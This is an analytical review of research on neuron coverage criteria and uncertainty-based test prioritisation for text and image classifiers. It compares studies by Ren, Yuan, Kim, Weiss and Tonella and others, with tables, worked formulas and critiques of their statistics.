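The tests of MNCOVER and LeCov did not control for novelty. Ren and colleagues did so by comparing adversarial texts with an equal number of texts containing label-preserving noise. They used a wider range of language models than earlier coverage studies, and also tested whether coverage reflects the variety of a test suite and whether it helps generate failing inputs.

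### Models, criteria and neurons

BERT is an example of an encoder, while GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoders. An encoder–decoder model processes its input like BERT and produces its output like GPT-2. Ren and colleagues chose models of all three types:

| Model | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Encoder | 12 million |
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million |
| T5 | Encoder–decoder | 220 million |
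| GPT-2 | Decoder | 1.5 billion |
| LLaMA | Decoder | 7 billion |

All six are small or old by the standards of 2026. The most detailed results are for BERT, T5 and LLaMA-2.

Four of the six are classification tasks: sorting news articles by topic, labelling film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarization.

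Ren and colleagues measured NC with three thresholds (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), KMNC with 10, 50 and 100 sections per neuron, NBC and SNAC. They also measured two versions of NLC, a criterion proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) that measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread. Finally, they included causality-aware coverage (CC), which represents the links between neurons as a graph and measures the share of links that statistical tests can recover from the suite's neuron outputs. Applying these eleven settings to three models or model types gives 33 results. They left out criteria that require exponentially more computation as the network grows, such as those that count paths through several layers.

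The neurons that Ren and colleagues count include the joined outputs of the attention heads and the values that the next step computes from them. Each neuron produces one value per token, and the researchers average these values over the text. Averaging avoids MNCOVER's problem of counting the same word separately at every position, but it can also hide the point at which a model goes wrong. If a neuron's output rises by 2 at one token of a 40-token review, its average rises by only 0.05.

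### Failing texts and harmless variants

The main experiment uses three sets of texts, each with 5,000 members:

- The originals are test inputs that the model classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
- The noisy texts are variants of the originals with small changes to characters or words that leave the model's prediction unchanged.
- The adversarial texts are variants that make the prediction wrong. They come from three attacks: DeepWordBug, which changes characters, TextFooler, which replaces words, and TextBugger, which does both.

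In one example, the model has to compare two questions. Changing "How" to "Htow" does not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" does.

Ren and colleagues measured how much coverage rose when they added either the noisy texts or the adversarial texts to the originals. Both combined suites contain 10,000 texts, so size cannot explain a difference in coverage between them. The table shows some of the increases in percentage points, with noise before each slash and adversarial text after it.

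| Criterion | Decoders | Encoders | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Adversarial texts raise NBC on decoders by 22.1 points, but harmless noise, the control, raises it by 21.6. On the encoder–decoder model, noise raises NBC more than adversarial text does.

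Across the 27 results for criteria that report a percentage, noise raises coverage by an average of 5.7 points and adversarial text by 5.9. Novelty could therefore account for about 95% of the rise, and the extra gain from failure is about 0.3 points. (Including the two versions of NLC lowers it to 0.23. Ren and colleagues give 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in another, and neither figure follows exactly from their table.)

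Two criteria distinguish adversarial text from noise somewhat better. With a threshold of 0.75, NC on decoders rises more than twice as much with adversarial text as with noise, and this result makes up 30% of the total extra gain. CC also responds more to failure in relative terms, since noise accounts for only about 59% of its rise over the three model types. However, CC never exceeds 4% in the classification experiments, so its advantage is half a percentage point or less.

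Even the 0.3 points may not be entirely due to the model's failures. The attacks and the noise make the same kinds of change, but an attack keeps editing until the prediction changes, so its texts may differ more from the originals. Ren and colleagues do not report how many edits each text contains.

The experiment also tests only one kind of failure. The model classifies all 5,000 originals correctly, so every failing input comes from an attack. Ordinary texts that the model misclassifies might affect coverage differently.

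### Why a significant difference can be useless

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random subsamples and used paired t-tests to check whether adversarial text consistently raised coverage more than noise. They report 26 tests, because coverage did not change in the other seven cases. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 16 of the 26 tests, but in none of the six on the two versions of NLC.

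A paired t-test measures how consistent a difference is relative to its size:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of runs)

Suppose the extra gains in five runs are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 points. Then t is about 15.8, far above the 2.1 needed for significance in a one-sided test with five runs. If every gain were a hundred times smaller, t would still be 15.8, so the test gives good evidence that the difference exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful.

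A tester would have to infer failures from coverage, but other properties of the texts affect coverage much more than whether they cause failures. Adding DeepWordBug's texts brings LLaMA-2's NBC to 67.5%, while adding TextFooler's brings it to 61.6%. Both sets consist entirely of failing inputs, yet the results differ by 5.9 points, about twelve times the 0.5-point difference between failing and harmless texts on decoders. DeepWordBug also gives higher NBC on BERT and T5. It misspells words, which probably breaks them into unusual tokens, much as typos did in the MNCOVER experiments. A suite with higher NBC than another may therefore contain more spelling mistakes rather than more failures.

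The p-value for NBC on the encoder–decoder model is also hard to reconcile with the coverage figures. It is 0.064, which Ren and colleagues describe as only slightly above the limit. But noise raised coverage more than adversarial text did, so a one-sided test of whether adversarial text raised it more should give a p-value above 0.5. If the test was two-sided, the figure is weak evidence that noise has the larger effect.

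### Variety and class balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 originals with suites made from a small subset of them. They filled one suite up to 5,000 texts with slightly altered copies of that subset, and made another that was larger still. A useful criterion should rank the originals first, the larger suite of near-copies second and the smaller one third. NBC does so on all three models:

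| Suite | LLaMA-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 different texts | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| More than 5,000 near-copies | 36.2% | 42.2% | 34.1% |
| 5,000 near-copies | 26.3% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

On the classification tasks, 26 of the 33 results had the expected order. Random rankings would produce that order in about five or six of the 33. On translation and summarization, 18 of 22 results had the expected order.

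The second and third suites differ in size, so their ranking by coverage is weak evidence about variety. The comparison between the first two is more informative because the suite of originals has fewer texts, so size can't explain any higher coverage it reaches. The originals had higher coverage in 30 of the 33 classification results. Two of the three exceptions are for BERT, where NC was at or near 100% for both suites, and the third is for a version of NLC.

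The near-copies are an easy case, however. The paper gives the size of the subset as 10% of the originals, or 500 texts, in one place and as 100 texts in another, so each text appears in either 10 or 50 versions. Comparing the texts themselves, for example by compression distance, would probably reveal that much repetition without running the model. A harder test would compare suites without near-copies, such as 5,000 reviews of action films and 5,000 reviews of many kinds of film.

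To test the effect of class balance, Ren and colleagues started with 2,500 texts from one class, then added 2,500 more from either the same class or a second class. On BERT, NC with a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0% for the original texts, 67.5% after adding texts from the same class and 83.0% after adding texts from a second class. Coverage rose in this order in 30 of 33 results.

Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help people choose a balanced set of texts when they can label only a few. But the objection to testRNN's results on seed categories applies here too, since the model's own predictions would give a rough count of the texts in each class without any coverage calculation. In this experiment the count would have been exact, because the model classified every text correctly.

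On LLaMA-2, taking half the texts from a second class raises NBC by 12.3 points when suite size is unchanged. NBC is therefore far more sensitive to the subject and form of the texts than to whether the model gets them right.

### Generating failures with three criteria

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage guidance helps generate failing texts. They started with 1,000 seeds and produced 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They avoided swapping words because it can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". The guided loop works like DeepStellar's.

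For translation and summarization, they measured the fall in the BLEU score.

| Guide | Failures in 10,000 mutants | Time, classification | Change in BLEU | Time, translation and summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not given | −7.11% | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s | −7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | −7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | −7.61% | 3,842 s |
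| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | −10.65% | 7,702 s |

With NC, the loop found 15 more failures than random mutation, which is well within chance because two runs of the same method could easily differ by 50. With NBC, it found 226 more, and with all three criteria together it found 456 more, an increase of 29%.

Ren and colleagues attribute the combined result to the three criteria capturing complementary aspects of the model's behaviour, but SNAC cannot contribute much. An input that raises SNAC has pushed a neuron above its training range for the first time, so by the standard definitions it also raises NBC. The combined loop keeps a mutant if any criterion rises, so it should keep the same mutants as a loop with only NC and NBC. The gain of 230 failures over NBC must then come from NC, which achieved almost nothing by itself, or from variation between runs, which the paper does not report.

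The random baseline may be unfair in the same way as DeepStellar's. Ren and colleagues describe it as random mutation of the initial dataset, while the guided loop can mutate earlier mutants, so its changes can accumulate. They credit part of the improvement to this accumulation over repeated rounds. A fall in BLEU is even more sensitive to accumulated changes, because a heavily altered sentence is harder to translate and may have a different correct translation.

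Running time also matters. At the random method's failure rate, finding another 456 failures would take about 2,870 more mutants. If the coverage calculation added the 265 seconds, random mutation could match the combined loop by testing about 11 mutants per second in that time, a modest speed for a small classifier on a graphics processor. On translation and summarization, the combined loop took more than two hours.

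Vekariya and colleagues found that coverage criteria for image classifiers differed far more in running time than in results. A run guided by KMNC took more than 52 hours on average. A run guided by a criterion that needs only the distances between inputs and the centre of each class in the model's internal space took about 128 minutes, and it achieved similar coverage and similar improvements after retraining. They did not test text models, but a criterion's running time is likely to matter even more on a transformer with billions of parameters.

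Ren and colleagues count failing texts without sorting them by type. The 2,045 failures could have many separate causes or mostly share a few, and the paper does not report how many of the 1,000 seeds they came from.

### NLC and why more tests can lower it

The two versions of NLC gave the least consistent results in these experiments. Yuan and colleagues designed the criterion to fix two weaknesses in older ones, which treat each neuron separately and reduce its output to categories such as "activated" or "not activated". NLC uses the exact outputs and takes account of how neurons vary together:

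NLC = sum over all layers of (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

m is the number of neurons in the layer, and cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test suite. Covariance is positive if the outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and near zero if they are unrelated. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its outputs spread.

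In the small network from the first section, input 1 gives outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 for neurons A and B, and input 3 gives 1.2 and 0.9. For a suite of these two inputs, the variances are 0.3025 and 0.09 and the covariance is 0.165. The covariance counts twice, once for each order of the neurons, so NLC = (0.3025 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.165) / 4 = 0.18. Adding input 2, with outputs 0.2 and 0.4, lowers NLC to 0.14 because input 2 lies close to input 1, which makes the outputs less spread out on average.

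Adding an input generally lowers a neuron's variance if the neuron's output on that input is within about one standard deviation of its mean. Slightly altered copies of existing texts often meet this condition. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, adding adversarial texts lowered NLC on every model, whichever attack produced them, and adding noise also lowered it.

Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem and proposed updating the value only when it rises, a version that Ren and colleagues call NLC+. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. The critical review *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, gives an example with one neuron. If two inputs with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the value stays there when two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 follow, because they would lower it. In the reverse order,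 the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard sets of test images 20 times each and found that the order alone could lower a model's NLC by up to 10.42%. That is a large error when the differences to be detected are less than one percentage point. The last layer also supplied more than 89% of the total on every image model they tested. In practice, NLC therefore mostly measures how varied the network's final outputs are, which a tester could examine without recording the other layers.

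As an alternative, they suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the outputs fill. They acknowledge that it would not solve the main problems, since it can also fall as tests are added. It would also be awkward to use on transformers, because the determinant is always zero for a layer with at least as many neurons as test inputs.

### The LSTM experiment with shuffled reviews

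Yuan and colleagues tested NLC mainly on images, but ran one text experiment on an LSTM that labels IMDB film reviews. The LSTM has 32,769 neurons when unrolled, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They compared the 17,500 test reviews with two artificial suites made by repeatedly shuffling the words of 100 reviews. One suite had as many texts as the test set and the other had ten times as many. They expected the real reviews to score highest because those are the most diverse, followed by the larger artificial suite. The table shows how much each suite raised coverage above the level the training data had reached.

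| Criterion | Real reviews | Shuffled, ten times as many | Shuffled, equal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.19% | 2.55% | 1.00% |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 1.92% | 5.31% | 2.99% |
| NBC | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| NLC | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |

NLC produced the expected order by a wide margin. Only one of the 26 settings of older criteria also produced that order, and its scores for the first two suites were close, at 25 and 24. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond more to the number of inputs than to their diversity.

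On transformers, Ren and colleagues found almost the reverse. KMNC ranked the original texts above the larger suite of near-copies in all nine cases, while NLC often failed to distinguish the two suites of near-copies. The difference may come from how the copies were made. Shuffling every word of a review produces gibberish that can put an LSTM into unfamiliar states, whereas Ren and colleagues made only slight edits. If so, older criteria detect repetition only when the copies stay very close to their originals.

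Kim and colleagues object to the expected order because a suite that looks repetitive to a person may still produce varied activity in the network. On CIFAR-10 images, they compared the average pattern of neuron activity in artificial suites with that in the full test set. The difference was about 190 times smaller for suites based on 100 random images than for suites based on 100 images from a single cluster. The objection also applies to Ren and colleagues' variety experiment, which follows the same design. But an average is a weak test of variety, because even a small random sample usually has nearly the same average as the set it comes from.

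### Should coverage track failures?

Yuan and colleagues also assumed that adversarial examples should raise coverage more than ordinary test data, because they reveal more faults. This held for NLC on images. On a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10, NLC rose by 1.0 with the test images and by 2.4 or 22.9 with adversarial ones, depending on the attack.

They then ran a control similar to label-preserving noise, altering 1,000 test images with the same attacks but leaving the predictions correct. With one attack, these images raised NBC by 3.33% on ResNet, although the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images had not raised it. The alteration itself evidently raised NBC, as in Ren and colleagues' later experiment. The altered images scored well below the full test set on NLC, but that set was ten times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong predictions.

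Kim and colleagues reject the assumption behind these tests because they see coverage and the ability to reveal faults as different properties. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 reviews with double negatives wrong, but only eight of 100 varied reviews. The first suite produces more failures but tests much less of the model's behaviour, so a good criterion should give it lower coverage. Similarly, in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug covers less code than a thorough suite that passes.

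They add that harmless variants can be useful tests. An attack that stops just short of changing the prediction moves an input closer to the boundary between two labels, where a later version of the model may mislabel it. To test this, they planted typical developer errors in a CIFAR-10 classifier, producing 101 faulty versions. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them and the harmlessly altered images detected 46. The altered images were clearly of some use, but a difference of two is too small to show that they are better.

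If coverage is meant to measure breadth, it should rise when a test suite reaches new behaviour, whether or not the model answers correctly. In that case, the equal gains that Ren and colleagues found from noise and adversarial text do not show that coverage is defective. Huang and colleagues made a similar case for testRNN.

The argument also weakens the case for coverage criteria. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers proposed the early criteria on the assumption that coverage correlates with adversarial inputs or errors, and supported them with experiments based on that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, those experiments would no longer support the criteria. Testers also could not use high coverage as a sign that a suite contains many failures, or use coverage to decide which texts people should check first. The claims that MNCOVER raises failure rates and that LeCov ranks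 likely failures first both depend on some link between coverage and failure.

Broad coverage is also harder to justify for neural networks than for ordinary software. In software, tests can't reveal a fault in a line of code they never run, so an uncovered line is a definite gap. But nobody has shown that a neural network's faults lie in particular sections of its neurons' ranges. A failing text may reach only sections that correctly classified texts have already covered, and an uncovered section may correspond to no fault.

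Kim and colleagues accept that coverage cannot be entirely independent of faults. They write that its primary goal is to make a test set strong enough to detect most of the faults that could appear in real use. They recommend comparing criteria on test suites that differ in how well they reveal real or planted faults, or using the criteria to guide a test generator.

Ren and colleagues' generation experiment follows the second recommendation, but it counts failures rather than faults. To follow the first, a researcher could plant known faults in a language model, build many test suites of equal size, and check whether suites with higher coverage detect more of the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did a similar study on image classifiers, estimating faults by grouping similar failures, and found that no coverage criterion correlated consistently with the number of faults.

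## Simple uncertainty scores compared with coverage

A tester who mainly wants to find failing inputs can rank inputs by how unsure the model is, which takes little computation, instead of using coverage. Feng and colleagues proposed one such method, DeepGini, and reported that it found failures much earlier than coverage did, but they measured this only on handwritten digits. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with 39 ranking methods and four case studies, one of which uses text.

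Each of the four case studies has an ordinary test set and a corrupted one. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models per case study because randomness in training can change which method looks best. Most of the study's 32,200 models are versions that they retrained on inputs the different methods selected.

### Ordinary and corrupted film reviews

The text model is a transformer that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy is about 84%, slightly lower than that of the LSTM in the testRNN experiments and low by 2026 standards.

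The corrupted test set mixes the original reviews with corrupted copies. A program replaces words with others that share their first three letters, as a bad autocompletion would, or that have similar spellings, as autocorrect might. It also introduces single-letter typos and synonyms that may not fit the context. Some of these changes, such as turning "not" into "now", could alter the correct label. Accuracy on the mixed set is about 80%.

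### Ranking by coverage and by surprise

Coverage describes a whole test suite, so a tester needs a rule to rank single inputs by it. Total coverage ranking measures each input's coverage separately and puts the highest first. Additional coverage ranking starts with the same input, then repeatedly picks the input that covers the most units not yet covered.

Suppose review A activates neurons 1 to 4, review B activates neurons 1 to 3, and review C activates only neuron 5. Total ranking orders them A, B, C, while additional ranking orders them A, C, B because B activates no neurons that A hasn't already covered. Additional ranking produces more varied tests, but its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs.

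Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, also uses the model's internal activations, but it measures how unusual they are compared with those on the training data. Weiss and Tonella tested several versions, including these:

- Distance-based surprise (DSA) = a / b. Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the class that the model predicts, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. If a is 2 and b is 4, surprise is 0.5. If a is 6 and b is 4, it is 1.5.
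- Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) is high when few training examples of the predicted class lie near the input.
- Mahalanobis surprise (MDSA) is the distance from the average activations of the predicted class, scaled by how much that class varies.

Surprise can also serve as a coverage criterion if the tester divides the scores into, say, 1,000 sections and counts how many the suite reaches. But each input reaches only one section, so once every reachable section has an input, additional ranking, which favors inputs that add coverage, has no basis for ordering the rest. Weiss and Tonella often got better results by ranking inputs directly by their surprise scores.

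### APFD, the average speed of finding failures

The study compares rankings by their Average Percentage of Fault Detection (APFD), which counts failures despite its name. For n inputs, of which m fail, at ranks r₁ to r_m:

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Suppose three of ten inputs fail. If they are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, APFD is 1 − 7/30 + 1/20 = 0.82. If they are at ranks 5, 8 and 10, it is 1 − 23/30 + 1/20 = 0.28. Random order gives 0.5 on average, and reversing the first ranking lowers its score from 0.82 to 0.18.

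A perfect ranking gets an APFD score of 1 − f/2, where f is the share of inputs that fail. The highest possible score is 0.85 in this example and about 0.92 for the ordinary film reviews, so APFD scores from test sets with different failure rates are not directly comparable.

### Results on the film reviews

The table gives the average APFD over the 100 models. The coverage rows use total ranking.

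| Family | Method | Ordinary reviews | Ordinary and corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | NC, threshold 0.75 | 26.5% | 30.8% |
| Coverage | KMNC, 2 sections | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Coverage | SNAC | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Coverage | NBC | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| Surprise | LSA | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Surprise | MDSA | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Surprise | DSA | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Uncertainty | Monte Carlo dropout | 60.4% | 56.6% |
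| Uncertainty | DeepGini, entropy or top probability | 73.5% | 68.9% |

The average failing review is about 26% of the way down the ranking with DeepGini, about 34% with DSA, and about 40% with NBC, the best coverage criterion here. Additional ranking changes the coverage scores by no more than 0.02 points. A few reviews probably cover nearly everything the test set can, so the order of the rest hardly changes.

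The three scores in the last row are identical because the task has only two labels, so this case study cannot show whether DeepGini is better than the plain top probability.

The most surprising figure is the 26.5% for neuron coverage, far worse than random order. Putting the reviews that activate the fewest neurons first would instead give 73.5% on the ordinary reviews and 69.2% on the mixed set, about the same as DeepGini. This is probably because more neurons pass the threshold when the model is confident. If so, low neuron coverage is an indirect sign of uncertainty here, and a tester who follows the usual advice to prefer high coverage would first examine the reviews the model is least likely to get wrong.

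### Where text differs from images

The other three case studies use images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. DeepGini scored between 71% and 98% on the ordinary images, DSA between 61% and 92%, and most coverage criteria around 50% or less. The highest score for a coverage criterion was SNAC's 70.4% on corrupted digits, where DeepGini scored 87.8%.

Monte Carlo dropout did much worse on text than on images. It runs the model many times, here 200, with some neurons randomly switched off each time, and measures how often the predicted label changes. It had the best score on the corrupted digits and clothing, but was 12 to 13 points behind the simple scores on the reviews.

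The image tasks also allow a real comparison between uncertainty scores because each has ten labels. DeepGini and the top probability differ by at most 0.3 points on the six image sets. Weiss and Tonella checked whether such differences were due to chance by comparing methods model by model with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They multiplied each p-value by 741, the number of possible pairs among 39 methods, to limit false positives from the many comparisons. The simple uncertainty scores were significantly better than coverage and surprise, with large effects. The differences among the uncertainty scores were negligible and not significant.

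*MetaSel* (2025) also notes that DeepGini does not consistently beat the top probability, and that the gap between the top two probabilities sometimes beats both. The choice of uncertainty score therefore matters little in practice.

Uncertainty scores are also faster to compute. Ranking an MNIST test set with DeepGini took less than 2 seconds, including running the model. Ranking by total coverage took 11 to 43 seconds, MDSA took one minute and DSA took nearly 18 minutes. KMNC with 1,000 sections per neuron took too long to finish, so Weiss and Tonella used only two. Their results therefore don't rule out that KMNC with more sections would rank failures better.

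### Why the type of failure matters

Feng and colleagues used adversarial images, which gave DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong label becomes more probable than the right one. This leaves the two probabilities close together, which is what an uncertainty score detects. On digits, DeepGini scored more than 98% with adversarial images but 87.8% with corrupted ones.

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of image classifiers, found that uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.3 with misclassification on ordinary images and about 0.6 when adversarial images were added. Surprise correlated weakly with misclassification, and coverage weakly or not at all. But uncertainty was more sensitive to the noise that attacks add than to whether the model was wrong, so experiments with uncertainty scores need the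 same label-preserving noise as experiments with coverage.

### Choosing inputs for retraining

Weiss and Tonella also used each method to choose retraining inputs from one half of the test data, then measured accuracy on the other half. This was the only experiment in which surprise did better than DeepGini on text. With the mixed set of reviews, retraining on a random selection gave 81.45% accuracy. DSA improved on that by 0.48 points, MDSA by 0.47 and DeepGini by 0.37, while neuron coverage did 0.78 points worse.

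The surprise score DSA led DeepGini by 0.11 points on the mixed set, which could easily be noise. DeepGini and the top probability rank the reviews identically, so they should select the same ones, yet their gains on ordinary reviews were 0.17 and 0.29 points. That difference of 0.12 points is slightly larger than DSA's lead and can only come from chance in retraining. Across all four case studies, DSA did not differ significantly from the simple uncertainty scores.

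### Inputs that fool uncertainty scores

Ranking test inputs by a model's uncertainty wastes effort on inputs it gets right with low confidence and misses those it gets wrong with high confidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how much each kind of input can degrade the ranking. They tested ten image classifiers on five datasets and included no text data.

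Hu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the most promising ones, to produce two kinds of image. The model classified the first kind correctly but with little certainty. On most datasets, its top label for these images had a probability of at most 0.5, and the second label was almost as likely. The model gave the second kind a wrong label with a probability above 0.95. Hu and colleagues added one kind at a time to the ordinary test set, increasing its size by a tenth, and then had each method select as many images as they had added.

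The measure of success is test relative coverage, the number of failures selected divided by the most that a selection of that size could contain. Despite its name, it is unrelated to neuron coverage. A selection of 100 images with 60 failures scores 0.6 if the test set has at least 100 failures. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Method | Ordinary images | Uncertain but correct images added | Confident failures added | Share of added failures found |
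|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The low scores for DeepGini and the top probability result largely from the experiment's design. The added images either had the most uncertain predictions in the set and were numerous enough to fill the whole selection, or had some of the most confident predictions. The experiment shows a worst case but doesn't measure how often real inputs cause this problem.

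The result for DSA is more informative because Hu and colleagues chose the images by their output probabilities, not their internal activations, so DSA could have found the confident failures. It found only 9% of them, no more than random selection. It also lost its ability to find ordinary failures, as its total score fell from 0.61 to 0.18. The simple uncertainty scores missed every added failure but found more failures overall than DSA.

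Images that a model classified correctly but with uncertainty also interfered with retraining. In 55 of 80 cases, a model became less accurate after retraining on images selected from a set that contained them. Hu and colleagues recommend combining output probabilities with features of the input. They did not test coverage criteria, so their experiment does not show whether coverage would find failures in which the model is confident.

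### Lowering the confidence of wrong answers

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, tried to make confident failures look uncertain. They start from the idea that some features inside the network contribute little to correct answers but can still push the model towards a wrong one. Their method works as follows:

1. Take training examples of one class that the model labels correctly with high confidence.
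2. Set one feature in a late layer to zero and measure how much the model's average confidence falls. Repeat this for every feature.
3. Mark the features whose removal matters least, typically about 5% of them.
4. For each test input that the model assigns to this class, set the marked features to zero and recompute the probabilities.
5. Rank the inputs by DeepGini, using the new probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.97 probability of being positive. If that probability depends partly on a feature that rarely matters for positive reviews, removing the feature might lower it to 0.70 and move the review up the ranking.

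Across eight image classifiers, FAST raised DeepGini's average APFD from 82.95% to 85.43% on ordinary images and from 71.18% to 73.61% on noisy ones. The only text model tested was an LSTM for film reviews, where APFD rose from 69.65% to 70.47%. Chen and colleagues suggest that features in text and audio are more entangled than in images, which makes harmful ones harder to remove. An APFD gain alone also doesn't measure how many confident failures moved up the ranking.

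Choosing which features to remove by their average output, or by how often they pass a threshold as in neuron coverage, worked less well and sometimes did worse than removing features at random. A neuron's activity therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it affects the answer.

FAST took about two minutes per 10,000 images on average, mostly for preparation that a tester does only once. Uncertainty scores alone took less than 5 seconds, and DSA took about 22 minutes.

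### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared 23 existing techniques with a new one, DuFP, on four image datasets and two text datasets. The text datasets were AGNews, which has news articles on four topics, and DBPedia, which has encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The text models were two versions of BERT, which is small and old by 2026 standards, and their accuracies were 93.5% and 99.0%.

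DuFP looks at the training examples closest to an input in the network's second-to-last layer. From their distances, it estimates how densely each class's training examples lie around the input, then calculates two scores:

- Ambiguity = estimated probability of the strongest competing class / estimated probability of the predicted class.
- Atypicality = 1 / density of the predicted class around the input.

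Suppose the model labels two articles "sport", and both classes have equally many training examples. Around the first article, the density is 0.2 for sport and 0.1 for business, so ambiguity is 0.5 and atypicality is 5. Around the second, the densities are 0.002 and 0.0001. Ambiguity is 0.05, but atypicality is 500 because the article is unlike almost everything in the training data. DuFP takes logarithms, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, and normally gives ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality a weight of 0.2.

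The corrupted texts contain the same kinds of damage as Weiss and Tonella's reviews. In the adversarial sets, half the texts are ordinary and half come from two attacks that replace words. The table gives APFD in percent.

| Method | AGNews: ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial | DBPedia: ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, total | 52.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
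| KMNC, additional | 76.9 | 67.4 | 62.5 | – | – | – |
| Top probability | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| DeepGini | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| FAST | 84.8 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 90.4 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| DuFP | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

DuFP scored best in five of these six text settings and in 14 of the 18 settings overall. Its lead over DeepGini averaged about 1.9 points on text and 4.3 on images, but two sets of adversarial images accounted for more than half of the lead on images.

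These results extend Weiss and Tonella's main finding to tasks with more than two labels. DeepGini and the top probability again score within about 0.01 points of each other, and both beat every coverage criterion on text. FAST gives no overall gain on BERT, even though Jialuo Chen is an author of both studies.

KMNC with additional ranking did surprisingly well on AGNews, far better than random order but still 8 points behind DeepGini on ordinary articles. It took over an hour, and Li and colleagues left it out on DBPedia, where it needed more than ten hours. DuFP took about two minutes on AGNews and 19 on DBPedia. Calculating uncertainty took less than a tenth of a second on each dataset, evidently not counting the time to run BERT.

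Neuron coverage is much worse than random order on DBPedia, as it was on film reviews. It is slightly better than random on ordinary AGNews articles, and it reaches 67.9% on one set of photographs. A tester therefore can't reverse the ranking and expect good results on a new task.

Surprise scored between 50% and 61% on ordinary text, but Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage, using the additional method. Scores near 50% are expected from that method and are not evidence against ranking inputs directly by surprise. The study also uses only one trained model per dataset, so its significance tests, unlike Weiss and Tonella's, do not account for random variation in training.

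### Can coverage or surprise find confident failures?

The best evidence for coverage comes from adversarial images. On images of house numbers, DeepGini scored 50.3%, no better than random order, while neuron coverage with total ranking scored 69.4%. On images of clothing, DeepGini scored 51.6% and neuron coverage 63.5%. Some of the attacks used keep altering an image after the model's prediction has changed, which probably leaves the model confident in the wrong answer. Neuron coverage seems to detect such images when uncertainty scores cannot.

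However, this experiment had no label-preserving noise, so neuron coverage may only detect that someone has altered the image. Its advantage also disappears on text, where DeepGini scored 75.8% and 82.7% on the test sets from two attacks, against 42.7% and 25.4% for neuron coverage. Both attacks typically stop once the label changes.

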